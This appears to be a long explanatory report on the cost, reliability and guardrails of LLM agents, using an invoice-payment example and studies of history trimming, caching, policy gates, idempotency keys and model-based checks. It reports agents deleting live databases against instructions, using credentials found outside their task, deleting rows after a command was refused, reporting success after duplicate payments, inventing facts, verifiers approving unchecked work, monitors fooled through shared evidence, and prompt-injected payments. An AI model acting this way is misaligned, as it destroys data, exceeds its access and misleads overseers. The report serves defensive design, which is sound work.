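A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness normally resends the whole history at every step. If the instructions, invoice and tool descriptions take 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model processes 5,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps. That is 0.48 million tokens for a 20-step invoice and 10.4 million for a 100-step case, so five times as many steps require almost 22 times as many tokens.

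At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, reading costs $0.48 for the 20-step invoice, nearly all of the $0.50 assumed earlier for model use. The 100-step case costs $10.40, more than the price of two human reviews. Coding agents already work at this scale. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports averages of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next.

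Agents also make more mistakes as the material grows. Zeng and colleagues took 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and e-mails into a spreadsheet, and enlarged the data from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens without changing the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96% to 15%, and GPT-5.2's from 72% to 21%. With more to read, the agents gave up searching sooner, ignored formatting instructions and altered figures they had read correctly. In one run, the agent found a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. An invoice agent that made this kind of error with a price could pay the wrong amount even if it cited the correct contract.

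The drop is not due to length alone. A larger data set also contains more courses to find and more entries to get right. The largest one exceeded Claude's limit of 200,000 tokens, so the harness cut off earlier text. *AgentLongBench* (2026) likewise found that context length did not fully explain agents' failures. The agents had particular trouble tracking things that changed over many steps and picking values out of dense tool output. The models in both tests are about a year old or more, and newer ones may handle more text.

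One way to keep bulky data out of the context is to let the model write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the result. In Zeng and colleagues' test with 128,000 tokens of data, GPT-5.2 completed 37 of 75 tasks this way, up from 29, and used 28% fewer tokens. The program can also fetch every page of results, which guards against the agent stopping at the first hundred. The invoice agent could use such a program to search a supplier's whole contract folder and return a single amendment.

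### Removing old results

Lodha and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested a simpler method on work close to the invoice example. A GPT-5 agent had to enter 50 hotel receipts in Microsoft's finance software, splitting each into 4 to 23 lines with the right categories and amounts. A receipt counted as complete only if the saved record showed an unallocated amount of exactly $0.00. Because the agent sometimes stopped to ask questions, a second model, GPT-4.1, played the user and answered them. Without it, GPT-5 completed only 8% of receipts.

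Before each call to the agent's model, the harness did the following:

1. It counted the tool results in the history. If there were more than five, it selected the oldest ones for removal, leaving five.
2. It removed each selected result together with the tool call that had produced it. The instructions stayed.
3. In one version, it also had a model summarise the last three messages it had removed, and put the summary in their place.

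The researchers compared both versions with the usual practice of keeping everything, and ran each one five times:

| What the agent could read | Receipts completed | Tokens for 50 receipts | Time for 50 receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours |
| Last five results | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours |
| Last five results and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours |

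The failures help to explain the improvement. With the full history, 73 runs failed, 34 of them because the agent relied on an outdated copy of the form. In one, it looked at an early copy and entered a $180 room charge that was already on the form. Keeping only five results reduced such failures to six, but the number of runs that stopped too early rose from 9 to 18 because the agent could no longer see how much of the receipt was left. Adding the summary cut early stops to three.

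The exact settings mattered only moderately. The agent completed 80% of receipts when it kept ten results, but used 50% more tokens than when it kept five. When it kept three, it completed 74%. The method also raised completion from 76% to 95% on travel receipts and from 76% to 96% on meals and gifts.

If a person had to finish every incomplete receipt at the illustrative $5, human work would cost $1.45 per receipt with the full history and 42 cents with summaries. That saving of about a dollar is much larger than the saving in tokens, which is worth about two cents at $1 per million. However, the paper's token totals look low. The full history used about 30,000 tokens per receipt, yet the researchers say complex receipts built up histories of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, which the harness would have sent many times. The ratios between the versions are probably more reliable than the totals.

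Mittal found the opposite effect. On his artificial tasks, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept the full history, and by about 50% when the harness shortened it. The two results are compatible if the effect of shortening the history depends on whether the agent can recover what was removed. The hotel agent could read the current form again at any time, so an old copy was at best redundant. In Mittal's tasks, which included keeping several account balances up to date, the agent needed its own earlier working. The early stops in the hotel test had a similar cause. The manufacturer can therefore drop old copies of a purchase order, which the agent can fetch again, but should keep the agent's reasons for accepting a price.

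### What caching changes

Lodha and colleagues also ran the hotel test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping only five results raised completion from 88% to 92% and cut tokens by 39%, yet the 50 receipts took 10.7 hours instead of 6.2. They don't explain the slowdown, but caching is one possible cause.

Providers can store the calculations for text a model has already read and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with GPT-5.1 in which 92% of the input tokens came from this store, which cut the input bill by 83%. Those figures imply a discount of about 90% on stored text. But when the harness removes an old result, the text no longer matches from that point on, and the model has to process the rest again at full price.

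Here are the illustrative costs of reading for the 100-step case, with that discount:

| What the harness sends | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.4 million | $10.40 | $1.22 |
| The last five results | 1.5 million | $1.47 | $1.01 |
| Up to 24 results, cut back to five when another arrives | 3.2 million | $3.20 | $0.53 |

Keeping only five results instead of sending everything cuts the cost by six-sevenths without caching, but by less than a fifth with it. The cheapest method with caching reads twice as many tokens as the five-result window, but it removes old results in batches, so most of each request matches the one before. For the 20-step invoice, caching would reduce the reading cost from 48 cents to about 9 cents, so the assumed $0.50 is conservative.

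Providers keep cached text for only a limited time, so if a case waits overnight for a supplier's reply, they may charge full price when it resumes. Caching also doesn't improve accuracy, because the agent can still act on an outdated form.

### Summaries, notes and sub-agents

When a history gets too long, the harness can replace most of it with a summary, which developers call compaction. The timing is difficult. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that if the harness waits until the context is nearly full, the agent has already worked for many steps with outdated and mistaken material. If the harness summarises at fixed intervals, it may interrupt a piece of work and discard details the agent still needs. When the agent is handling an invoice, a sensible time to compact would be just after it has settled the price question.

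Anthropic advises developers to first make sure the summary captures everything relevant, then shorten it. The benefit of summarizing can still be small. In Zeng and colleagues' test, two models each completed two more of the 75 tasks with summaries, while GPT-5.2 completed two fewer, differences small enough to be chance. Repeated rewriting is riskier. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that kept a document of lessons from its work and rewrote all of it after each task. At one step the document shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no document.

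A more drastic option is a context reset, which ends the session and starts a new agent with a handover file. Anthropic found that a reset gives the model a clean start, which a summary doesn't, but adds delay and cost. The file must also contain enough information for the new agent to continue the work. The event log that Anthropic keeps outside the context also guards against lost details, because the agent can reread parts of it, for example before taking an action.

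An agent can also keep its own notes in a file. In one demonstration, Claude kept tallies and maps over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game and picked up where it had left off after its context was cleared. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file, and that most of the effort in commercial products goes into making the agent recoverable, secure and observable. With a note-taking tool, GPT-5.2 completed 33 tasks instead of 29 in Zeng and colleagues' test, but DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, completed six instead of eight.

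The agent could save a false memory. After one accepted invoice, it might note that "this supplier may charge 4% more" and wrongly apply the increase to orders placed before March. It would then repeat the mistake whenever it relied on the note. A safer note would link to the amendment and include its dates, so that the agent could check the source.

Zhang and colleagues developed ACE, a more careful way to accumulate notes. One model call attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns the lessons into short separate entries. Ordinary software then adds these to a playbook and removes duplicates. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or did harm. The system changes individual entries and never rewrites the whole playbook, so one bad update can't wipe out the rest. On AppWorld, a test of how well agents use simulated e-mail, files and other applications,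 ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%.

The method depends on reliable feedback. In AppWorld, the agent could learn from whether its code ran, and it did almost as well without seeing the correct answers (57.2%). When labelling terms in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook. When it updated a playbook as it worked, it scored 76.7% if it was told the correct answers but only 67.3% if it wasn't. The manufacturer's clerks provide this feedback whenever they correct the agent, but the agent learns little from an invoice that nobody checked, because a wrong payment can look like a correct one.

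The main agent can also hand part of a task to a sub-agent with its own context. Anthropic describes sub-agents that read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, which keeps the search out of the main agent's context. Running several agents can be expensive. When Anthropic had Claude build a program for making video games, a harness with separate planning, building and testing agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the multi-agent version produced a game that worked.

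Sub-agents can also make results worse if the main agent briefs them badly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34% in Zeng and colleagues' simple harness and 27% in Anthropic's agent framework, which encouraged it to use sub-agents. The model launched many sub-agents without the tools they needed, had to redo the work itself, and then made up some of the missing details. For an invoice, a sub-agent is worth considering only if the contract folder is large. It should return the exact clause and its location, because a paraphrase could leave out the date the price depends on.

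### Prompting or fine-tuning

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. This changes the model's internal parameters, whereas the methods so far change what the model reads. A fine-tuned model may need fewer instructions, and a small one may be able to do a narrow job that otherwise takes a larger, more expensive model.

Shortening the instructions through fine-tuning saves a modest amount. If fine-tuning made 3,000 of the 5,000 starting tokens unnecessary, it would save 60,000 tokens per invoice over 20 steps, or $600 a month for 10,000 invoices at the illustrative price. With caching, the saving falls to about $90, less than the cost of two hours of a clerk's time. Fine-tuning would also have to improve accuracy or allow a much cheaper model to justify the work of preparing the examples and testing the result.

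Fine-tuning is a poor fit for rules that change, because nobody can find and delete an expired amendment in a model's parameters the way a purchasing manager can delete a line from a document. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about outdated information, and add that a context is readable by people and generally cheaper to adapt than a model is to train. They didn't test a fine-tuned model as a baseline, so their results don't show which approach is more accurate. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a stable, frequent task with thousands of checked examples, such as reading the fields of scanned invoices.

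Fine-tuning and written documents differ most when the company replaces the base model. The company can reuse its documents with the new model, but it has to repeat any fine-tuning and testing, or stay with the old model while others improve. In Li and colleagues' test, the same skills helped all 18 combinations of model and harness, though the gain ranged from 4 to 26 points. Some models with skills also beat stronger models without them. For example, GLM 5.1 passed 58% of tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5 in the same harness passed 52% without them. The company should keep its checked examples even if it never fine-tunes, since it can use them to test any model.

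A better model can make some written instructions unnecessary, just as it can make context resets unnecessary. When Anthropic moved its coding harness to Claude Opus 4.6, it no longer had to divide the work into short stages, but it kept the separate planner because the model attempted too little without one. Its engineer had first tried removing many parts at once, which hurt performance and made it hard to tell which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time and checking the result worked better. The manufacturer could prune its invoice instructions the same way, as long as it keeps the rules that come from its contracts, which even a better model can't guess.

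## Building guardrails

The manufacturer's instructions tell the invoice agent to stop when two contract amendments conflict, but the model can fail to follow them. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the model that can block, change or pause an action before it takes effect. It works the same way whether the agent has misread a contract, lost track of one of its instructions or followed a false instruction planted in an invoice.

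Some guardrails guarantee more than others. An agent can't misuse access it never receives. A rule in code always enforces its condition, though the condition may be incomplete. A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't ensure that payments are correct. A second model that checks the agent's actions will miss some errors, and so will a person who approves payments without reading them closely.

### One payment request

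Suppose the agent has accepted the price of $5.20 and asks to pay the $2,080 invoice for brackets. With illustrative limits, the request would meet these guardrails in turn:

| Guardrail | What happens to the request | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access the agent lacks | The payment tool has no field for a bank account. The harness takes the account from the supplier's record, which the agent can't edit. | The record is out of date |
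| Rules in code | The supplier is on the approved list, 400 brackets have arrived, the invoice is unpaid, and $2,080 is no more than 400 × $5.00 × 1.04. | The agent found the wrong amendment, so the 4% is wrong |
| Limits | The payment is under $5,000, the supplier's total for the month is under $20,000, and the agent has made 20 of its 60 permitted tool calls. | Many small payments are wrong |
| Check by a second model | The model reads the amendment and decides that "steel fittings" includes brackets. | The second model is wrong too |
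| Human approval | Only payments of $5,000 or more, or to a recently changed account, need it. This one joins a batch that goes to the bank at 5 p.m. | Nobody notices the error before 5 p.m. |

The company can let the payment through without approval because holding it until 5 p.m. leaves a few hours to reverse it. The limit on tool calls also caps the cost of a stuck run. With the token counts and price assumed earlier, the input tokens for 60 steps cost at most $3.84.

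The rules in code must get their facts from the finance system, because the agent could give the wrong number of brackets received. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that a manager has approved something has no effect. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so the agent needs a new approval to retry a failed payment.

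The wording of a rule also matters when data is missing. If a supplier has no recorded status, a rule that forbids payments to blocked suppliers lets the payment through, while a rule that requires an approved supplier stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for approvals and authorisations.

### Taking access away

Restricting an agent's access helps only if it blocks every way the agent could cause the harm. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open models on routine database jobs, first with the account from each database's quick-start guide, usually an administrator's, and then with a restricted account based on the vendor's security advice. On Valkey, a fast data store, the share of runs that permanently lost original records fell from 11% to zero. On PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, it stayed at 4.9%.

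Most of the Valkey losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account couldn't run. On PostgreSQL, the restricted account couldn't drop or empty a table in one command, but it could still delete rows. When the job was to free disk space, some agents had a command refused and then deleted rows from the same table. This happened in 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, another relational database. The comparison covers only about a dozen tasks per database. Companies would normally use stronger models, but these may be better at finding ways around the restrictions.

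The manufacturer could make the same mistake by stopping the agent from editing bank accounts but letting it add suppliers. The agent could then add an existing supplier again with a new account number.

### Turning written policy into code

Someone has to convert the company's policy into rules, and a model can do much of that work in advance. NOMOS does it in four steps:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
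2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions that people have written. It makes five attempts.
3. Software compares each candidate with the list of tools, repairs or rejects those that can't work, and keeps the ones that most of the attempts produced.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, and a gate applies them to every tool call. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the clause to the agent, which can try something else.

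Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated airline and retail customer service, with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
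| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the airline tasks, the agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it. It completed no fewer tasks with the gate, because most of the changes it made without it were violations. The small drop in completed retail tasks could be due to chance. The benefit depends partly on how strictly one reads the rule that customers must confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gain in retail tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

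Rules that a model extracts aren't safe to enforce unchecked. Of the candidate rules, 29 of the 79 for the airline and 7 of the 53 for retail could not work as written. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers.

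Other rules run without errors but enforce the wrong thing. One telecoms policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by testing the rule on past successful runs, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The manufacturer can likewise test a new rule on last month's correctly paid invoices before turning it on.

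A gate in code also decides in microseconds and avoids the cost of a model call. A model-based verifier that Yu and colleagues built for comparison made runs take 74% longer. People still have to write the list of conditions, such as "the supplier is approved", and keep the policy up to date.

Some systems still rely on a model for part of the check. *VeriGuard* (2025) turns a request such as a ban on e-mailing people outside the company into a Python function, but a language model extracts the details that the function checks. If the model misreads the address, the function checks the wrong address, even if its code is correct. For a payment, the gate should read the amount directly from the tool call.

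### Paying once

When a request to pay a supplier times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived, the payment went through but the reply was lost, or the bank is still processing it. Giving up could leave the supplier unpaid, and trying again could pay them twice.

Checking whether an action has already happened before retrying it prevents some duplicates, but not all. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 simulated episodes in which messages failed in various ways. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they looked for the result before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, they found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. Li proves that checking cannot prevent these duplicates unless there is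 a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that travels with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment service doesn't pay again. Conventional software usually resends an identical request, so a key calculated from the request's contents works well enough. An agent may write the request afresh each time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and a time period. If the agent rewords the payment note, or retries in the next period, the key changes:

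| | First request | Retry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment note | "Invoice 4471, brackets" | "Inv. 4471, 400 steel brackets" | |
| Key from the contents | a91f | 3c07 | Two payments |
| Key from the invoice | supplier 118, invoice 4471 | supplier 118, invoice 4471 | One payment |

With the second kind of key, the service either returns the original result or, as the payment company Stripe does, rejects a request whose details have changed. In both cases, the service sends no more money.

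The harness should create the key, because agents don't always handle keys correctly. When Li let every action that needed a key accept one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. When agents retried requests that were still in progress, the retries that reused the original key caused no duplicates. In 56 of these retries, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of the 56 caused duplicates. In two others, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates.

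When delays vary widely, waiting before checking works less well than attaching keys. In a test with delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking avoided both duplicates and omissions in 84% of episodes, and episodes lasted 50 simulated minutes on average. A harness that attached keys avoided both in 94% of episodes, which took a minute and a half on average. If the bank doesn't support keys, the manufacturer's harness can keep its own list of payments with an unknown outcome and block repeats of them until someone has checked with the bank. Otherwise, the agent might not tell the company about a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

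Invoices paid in instalments need a separate key for each instalment. The key also won't prevent a duplicate payment if the supplier sends the same bill again as invoice 4471-A. A rule that compares the total quantity billed on an order with the quantity received would catch the duplicate, because the two invoices would add up to 800 brackets, more than the company received.

### Checks by a second model

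Code can't easily decide whether "steel fittings" includes brackets, so the manufacturer might use a second model for that check. The best-documented example of such a check is in coding, where Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first pass that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second pass that rechecks only what the first one blocked. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

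The first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured these misses on only 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

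Results vary greatly with the kind of error. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode's check blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands planted, while paid testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode did much worse in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches. It missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the checking model, but even among those that did, it missed 70% of the ones it should have blocked.

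The invoice check would handle ambiguous cases more often than obviously dangerous ones, so the manufacturer can't assume the 89% applies and needs to measure the check on its own disputed invoices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What false alarms cost

A false alarm stops or flags correct work. Suppose a check runs at every step and wrongly stops 1% of correct actions. If the false alarms are independent, a 20-step run without errors has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of finishing uninterrupted, so the check interrupts about 18% of these runs. The share would be lower if the false alarms clustered in runs involving a few unusual suppliers.

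The manufacturer's 10,000 invoices involve 200,000 actions a month. If 0.5% of them are wrong and the check catches 90% of those, the illustrative figures are:

| | Wrong actions | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 199,000 |
| The check raises an alarm | 900 | 1,990 |
| The check lets the action through | 100 | 197,010 |

The check raises 2,890 alarms, but only 31% of them are real errors. Reviewing them all at $5 each costs $14,450, or about $16 per real error. That is well worth paying if each of those errors would have cost $100.

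The check becomes less cost-effective as the agent improves. If only 0.05% of actions are wrong, the same check catches 90 errors and raises 1,999 false alarms. The check is as accurate as before, but each error caught now costs $116 in reviews, which is more than the error itself would cost.

The company can reduce the number of alarms by checking only the final payment request. If any wrong step makes the payment wrong, about 950 of the 10,000 payments would be wrong. A check with the same accuracy would catch about 860 of them and raise 90 false alarms. Nine in ten alarms would be real, and reviews would cost under $5,000. Earlier steps are worth checking mainly when they can do harm themselves, as an edit to a supplier's record could.

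The company can also return a blocked action to the agent before involving a person. In Claude Code, the agent tries another approach, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt by the agent, which is far cheaper than a review. This is riskier for payments, because an agent whose payment was blocked might send the same wrong amount in a way that the check accepts.

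### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the company's systems. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The deletion took about nine seconds.

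The agent needed an access token to do this. Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane, writes in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, and that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) reports that the token was meant for managing internet domains. The agent had explicit safety rules in its configuration, and it later wrote that it had broken them and guessed. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* rightly cautions against treating that statement as a real confession. The statement is also weak evidence of why the agent acted.

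*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of the incident. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, during which customers could undo them, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Crane said the backups were gone too. Railway says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that it keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Its chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, although by then PocketOS's crisis had lasted more than a day.

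The surest guardrail would have been to keep the token out of any file the agent could read. A token restricted to staging would also have prevented the deletion. A rule in code against deleting live storage would have worked if it had identified the volume by its unique ID, because the volumes had the same name. Limits on spending or repeated attempts would not have stopped the agent, because it needed only one command.

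A model-based check might have helped. Anthropic says auto mode should block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, but it misses 17% of overeager actions of this kind. Human approval would have worked if the request had made clear that the volume was live and the approver had read it. Crane argues that confirmation must require a step the agent can't complete by itself, such as entering a code sent by text message. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, which would have let Crane undo the mistake but would not have prevented it.

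Other agents also sometimes use credentials they come across. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table, and agents with restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 runs. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 runs in which it saw the password. Restricting the agent's own account therefore isn't enough if the agent can find a more powerful credential.

Similar incidents have continued. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 during a declared freeze on changes, and one at DataTalks.Club that deleted a database and its automatic backups in February 2026. In both cases, as at PocketOS, instructions didn't stop the agent, and the data survived because there were copies the agent couldn't reach. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000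 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

A payment is harder to reverse than a database is to restore, because a backup cannot recover money from a supplier's account. The manufacturer therefore has more reason than PocketOS to delay irreversible actions.

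### When an allowed action is wrong

In one scripted test, Kaya and colleagues ran a clean-up meant for staging on live data. Restricted accounts and a list of forbidden commands failed to stop it, alone or together, because the account was allowed to delete rows. Yu and colleagues found the same problem with payments. In a simulated bank where attackers planted instructions in the data, an agent without a gate did what the attackers wanted in 46.5% of cases. With the gate, it never paid the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases it sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

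Stricter rules catch more of these errors but also block more legitimate work. The bank's gate also blocked a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. On Slack tasks, a stricter version of one rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent could complete from 57.1% to 14.3%.

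Guardrails can miss errors in the records they rely on. If the manufacturer's warehouse recorded 400 brackets when only 380 arrived, an invoice for 400 would match both the order and the receipt. If the supplier was approved and the price was right, the payment would pass every guardrail, and the company would pay $104 for 20 brackets it never received.

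## Detecting errors and recovering from them

The $104 payment for 20 missing brackets is a silent error. To find it, the company needs evidence that the agent didn't use, such as the carrier's delivery note or a stock count that comes up 20 short.

There are five main ways to check finished work, and each misses something:

| Check | Example | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile with another record | Compare the month's payments with the bank statement and the supplier's statement | Missing, duplicate and altered payments | Errors that both records contain |
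| Read the record again | Fetch the payment entry after posting it | Requests that failed or only partly worked | A wrong amount that the system stored correctly |
| Test the output | Recalculate quantity times price | Anything that breaks a written rule | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Ask a second model to judge | Ask whether the amendment covers these brackets | Misreadings and weak reasoning | Mistakes that both models make |
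| Compare repeated runs | Process the invoice twice and compare the amounts | Mistakes that vary from run to run | Mistakes the agent makes every time |

Reading the record again takes only one more tool call. The harness should do it automatically, because agents notice an error message more reliably than a wrong value. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in tool results. Agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. The bank can still reject a correctly entered transfer the next morning, so the company also has to reconcile its payments with the bank statement.

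Comparing repeated runs can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answer, but it finds few of them if they cluster in hard cases. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 invoices go wrong each month, as estimated earlier for the design in which software handles most steps, and the agent would get 200 of those wrong in the same way every time. Running every invoice a second time, with the payment tool switched off, costs $5,000 at the illustrative $0.50 each. The second run can expose at most the other 50 errors, which would have cost $5,000, so the company would at best break even before paying anyone to investigate the disagreements.

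### When the judge shares the agent's blind spot

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its value, because most invoices are correct. A judge that approved all 10,000 would be 97.5% accurate and catch none of the 250 errors. The company needs to know how often the judge approves invoices the agent got wrong.

A judge's miss rate can be much higher than tests suggest if the judge and the agent rely on the same evidence. A judge that misses 10% of errors would leave 25 of the 250. But if 100 of the errors come from an outdated amendment in the contract folder, and the judge reads the same amendment, it will probably accept all 100. With 15 misses among the other 150, 115 errors would remain, costing the company $11,500 instead of $2,500. A judge from another developer would do little better with the same outdated document.

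Wang and colleagues summarise Luca Zanolini's study of monitors, which are models that approve or block actions. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9%. For every 10,000 correct payments, the first rule would needlessly stop 740 and the second 90. Reviewing them would cost $3,700 and $450 respectively, at the illustrative price of $5 per review.

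The judge should therefore inspect the evidence directly. According to the same paper, a judge that inspected intermediate files on 55 software development tasks outperformed an ordinary model judge and was as reliable as human evaluation. The manufacturer's judge could fetch the delivery note and the list of amendments in force instead of relying on the agent's summary.

LLM judges are worse at locating mistakes than at detecting them. In 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake under a third of the time. A judge may therefore correctly flag a payment as wrong but point the clerk to the wrong document.

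### What happened in 95 failed runs

Agents often have the evidence they need to detect an error but don't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They traced each failure to its earliest cause, then checked whether any evidence contradicted the error, how the agents responded, if at all, and which controls might have helped.

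The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, or around the fourth step of a 20-step invoice workflow. A median of 67% of the run then passed before the failure became visible. In 42% of runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In another 11%, an agent misread or overlooked results.

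In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

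An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Only four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption, so the agents got stuck again.

In 44 runs, an agent checking other agents' work wrongly accepted it. The fault was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs and an invented fact in another 16. In six, the agents had received a garbled version of the task, so the verifier approved an answer to the wrong question. Checking the final answer alone can't catch all of these faults, so the verifier also needs the original request and the source of each important fact.

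Wang and colleagues then estimated which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
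| Human review | 33% |
| Tests of the output | 21% |

These figures are judgements about where a control could have acted. The researchers did not rerun the agents with the controls in place, so nobody knows how many failures each control would have prevented.

Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated the mistake.

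The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes most runs in which an agent noticed an error and corrected it. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, and the absence of complete corrections doesn't show that agents never recover. In a few of the failed runs, agents repaired one error and then failed because of another.

A Claude model annotated the runs from written instructions, and the researchers have not measured how well people would agree with its annotations. They did compare them with existing human labels for 88 runs, and in 59% of these the model placed the start of the error within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. Those 88 runs were attempts to answer research questions, and in 92 of all 95 runs the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside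 system. The study is therefore better evidence about neglected information than about how to undo actions such as payments.

Without relying on the model's annotations, Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An invoice harness with a similar flaw could turn a provider's error message into an approval. The harness should mark such a case as unfinished instead.

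### A cheap screen before an expensive judge

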